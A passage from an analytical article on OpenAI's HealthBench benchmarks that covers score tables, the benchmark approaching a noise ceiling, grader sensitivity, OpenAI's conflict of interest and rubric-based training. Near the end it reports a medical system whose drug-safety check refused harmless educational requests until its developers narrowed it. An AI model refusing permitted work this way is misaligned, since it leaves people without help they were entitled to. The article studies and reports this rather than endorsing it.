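| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 | 56.5 | 58.4 | 31.5 | 95.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | 57.0 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 95.5 |
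| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57.7 | 57.0 | 58.7 | 32.7 | 95.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7 | 55.8 | 55.4 | 32.0 | 95.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | 58.3 | 56.9 | 36.6 | 95.5 |

OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on 22 September, 19 days after publication, because it had misconfigured the original tests. The table doesn't include OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had released by November, according to the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2026).

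The original HealthBench no longer separates these models well. Astra leads GPT-5.5 by only 1.8 points, compared with 12.9 on HealthBench Professional. Astra ranks first with the length adjustment but behind both GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.5 without it. None of the five models matches the 0.60 that OpenAI reported for o3 in 2025, before it adjusted HealthBench scores for length. This may be because o3 wrote longer replies or because OpenAI changed its test settings.

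OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for its strongest models, meaning that the remaining differences in their scores largely reflect flaws and randomness in the test. Physicians' differing priorities could be one cause, because nothing in a conversation indicates which physician wrote the rubric. OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional instead, and says that gains on that test have predicted gains on OpenAI's other, unpublished tests much better.

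Cruz and Rey-Blanco tested their own system, which uses Google's Gemini models, on HealthBench Professional. They report a score of 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as the grader, above OpenAI's 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, but the lead is within the margin of error. When Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the system, its score rose to 65.9.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco also found that a small choice in the test software can change the score by more than that lead. In 115 of the 525 tasks, the user asks a follow-up question, such as a request to put permitted foods in a table. The standard software passed on only the last message, which in that example didn't include the diet the user meant. Passing on the whole conversation raised the score from 61.0 to 66.0, with Gemini as the grader and no change to the system. They say that OpenAI hasn't documented which method it used for ChatGPT for Clinicians.

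### From scores to product claims

OpenAI has cited these benchmarks in its product announcements. At the launch of ChatGPT for Clinicians, it reported that the product outperformed physicians on HealthBench Professional. In June 2026, it said that the improved GPT-5.5 Instant performed about as well as its frontier models on a group of health evaluations that included HealthBench Professional. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, so such claims matter to many more people than those who read benchmark papers. For ChatGPT Health, the documented connection is that some of its physician advisers also advised on HealthBench, which OpenAI confirmed in Becker's Hospital Review's *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*.

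OpenAI also uses evidence other than HealthBench scores. It monitors ChatGPT's health replies automatically and says the share with at least one possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. In November 2026, it announced software agents that work in patients' electronic records. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, reports that physicians judged these agents directly and rated 99% of the model's actions safe across 325 reviewed tasks. In 646 assessments, they rated its help "very" or "extremely" useful 93% of the time. Direct ratings don't depend on a rubric's weights, but OpenAI still chooses the tasks and decides which results to announce.

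### The conflict of interest

OpenAI selected the physicians for HealthBench, designed the scoring, supplies the standard grader and tests its own models on the benchmark. It then uses the results to promote products. The Decoder calls OpenAI's testing of its own models on its own benchmark an "obvious methodological wrinkle". Cruz and Rey-Blanco also warn of a conflict of interest when the company behind a benchmark sells models, though their own company sells the system they tested.

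The conflict could affect the scores even if nobody cheats. Suppose OpenAI's researchers believe a good reply starts with the main advice, uses headings and ends with warning signs. They might choose physicians and criteria that fit this view, and train their models to write this way. The models would then score well partly because the same people shaped both the replies and the test.

A peer reviewer for Nature Medicine called this problem "epistemic circularity". The journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) covers a study by Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues that compared general-purpose models with two specialised clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The study's first version used GPT-4.1 to grade GPT-5 and the other systems on HealthBench. The reviewer argued that shared methods and style would favour OpenAI's models, particularly on subjective qualities such as communication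 and handling uncertainty. Another reviewer thought it highly likely that OpenAI had privileged knowledge of the benchmark while developing later models, but offered no direct evidence.

Vishwanath and colleagues responded by replacing GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They also added a test in which physicians, rather than a model, graded the answers without using OpenAI's criteria. Twelve physicians rated answers to 100 questions that clinicians had asked during their work at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. Three physicians rated each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written it.

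| System | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.62 |
| GPT | 3.54 |
| Claude | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All 12 physicians ranked the three general-purpose models above the clinical tools, which supports the study's main finding on HealthBench. The results give less support to OpenAI's lead over its main competitors. GPT-5.2 had the highest score on HealthBench, but the physicians rated Gemini slightly higher, and the differences among the top three weren't statistically significant. The 100 questions tested could easily be too few to detect a small advantage. The physicians agreed only weakly on the exact ratings of individual answers, though their ratings rarely differed by more than one point.

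The new questions were also connected to OpenAI, because clinicians had originally sent them to the hospital's private version of GPT. The clinicians may have asked the kinds of questions they expected GPT to handle well. The first reviewer accepted the changes as an improvement but said that some circularity remained, and that the physicians' ratings should be the main evidence, with HealthBench as a supplement.

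### What outside checks can establish

OpenAI's main defence is that it published the conversations, criteria and code. This defence is substantial because much of the evidence against HealthBench, including the contradictory criteria and the disagreements among physicians, comes from researchers who examined data OpenAI could have kept private.

Experts outside OpenAI also praised the benchmark. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Fierce Healthcare that grading each reply against physician-written criteria was "a very good way to do such evaluations". Justin Norden, who runs the healthcare AI company Qualified Health, welcomed a benchmark that others could verify. Ethan Goh was more measured, saying it helped fill the gap "somewhat" at a time when many companies were evaluating their health products poorly. All three commented when OpenAI released HealthBench,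 before outside researchers had analysed the data in detail.

Independent reruns can reveal calculation errors, selective reporting and sensitivity to the grader. In Inspect Evals' tests from December 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.1 outscored Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro (0.443). These tests show that others can reproduce OpenAI's lead. But they used OpenAI's criteria and another OpenAI model as the grader, so they don't test whether the criteria favour replies in OpenAI's style.

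Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system, built on a competitor's models, did at least as well as OpenAI's product on OpenAI's benchmark, which is some evidence against a crude bias towards OpenAI. However, they had improved the system by studying the criteria that earlier versions failed. Anyone can do this because the rubrics are public. The rubrics may also end up in models' training data, which could raise the models' scores without making them more useful to patients.

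Another defence, reported by The Decoder, is that OpenAI's models also rank at the top of outside evaluations such as Stanford's MedHELM and MedMarks. These evaluations are useful checks to the extent that their criteria differ from HealthBench's. MedHELM may not be fully independent of HealthBench, because Nigam Shah said in 2025 that his team looked forward to including HealthBench in its work on MedHELM.

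In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index*, which doesn't use HealthBench, with 61 points, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 52. Medical knowledge makes up 30% of the index, and much of the rest covers professional tasks, reasoning over long records and the use of software. A model could be better at these and still be worse at explaining a fever to a parent, so the ranking doesn't prove that HealthBench favours OpenAI.

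### Building towards the criteria

Cruz and Rey-Blanco gave their system a check for dangerous combinations of drugs and medical conditions. When they applied it to every task, the system's score fell by 13.8 points on a sample of 50 tasks, partly because it refused harmless educational requests that mentioned drugs. They then limited the check to documents such as prescriptions and discharge instructions. This was probably sensible, but it shows that a benchmark's scoring can influence how developers balance caution and usefulness.

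Training on rubrics makes this influence more direct, because a model learns to write whatever earns points. If a physician deducts 5 points for leaving out a warning, training can lead the model to include similar warnings in its replies to thousands of people. A physician's preference for more detail, or for sending people to hospital sooner, could spread in the same way. The NAVER team and *Health-SCORE* have both trained models with rubrics, which measurably changed the style and length of the replies. OpenAI says that physicians' feedback on more than 700,000 example replies informs how ChatGPT responds and becomes rubrics that researchers use to measure its performance, but it doesn't say that it uses HealthBench itself as a training reward.
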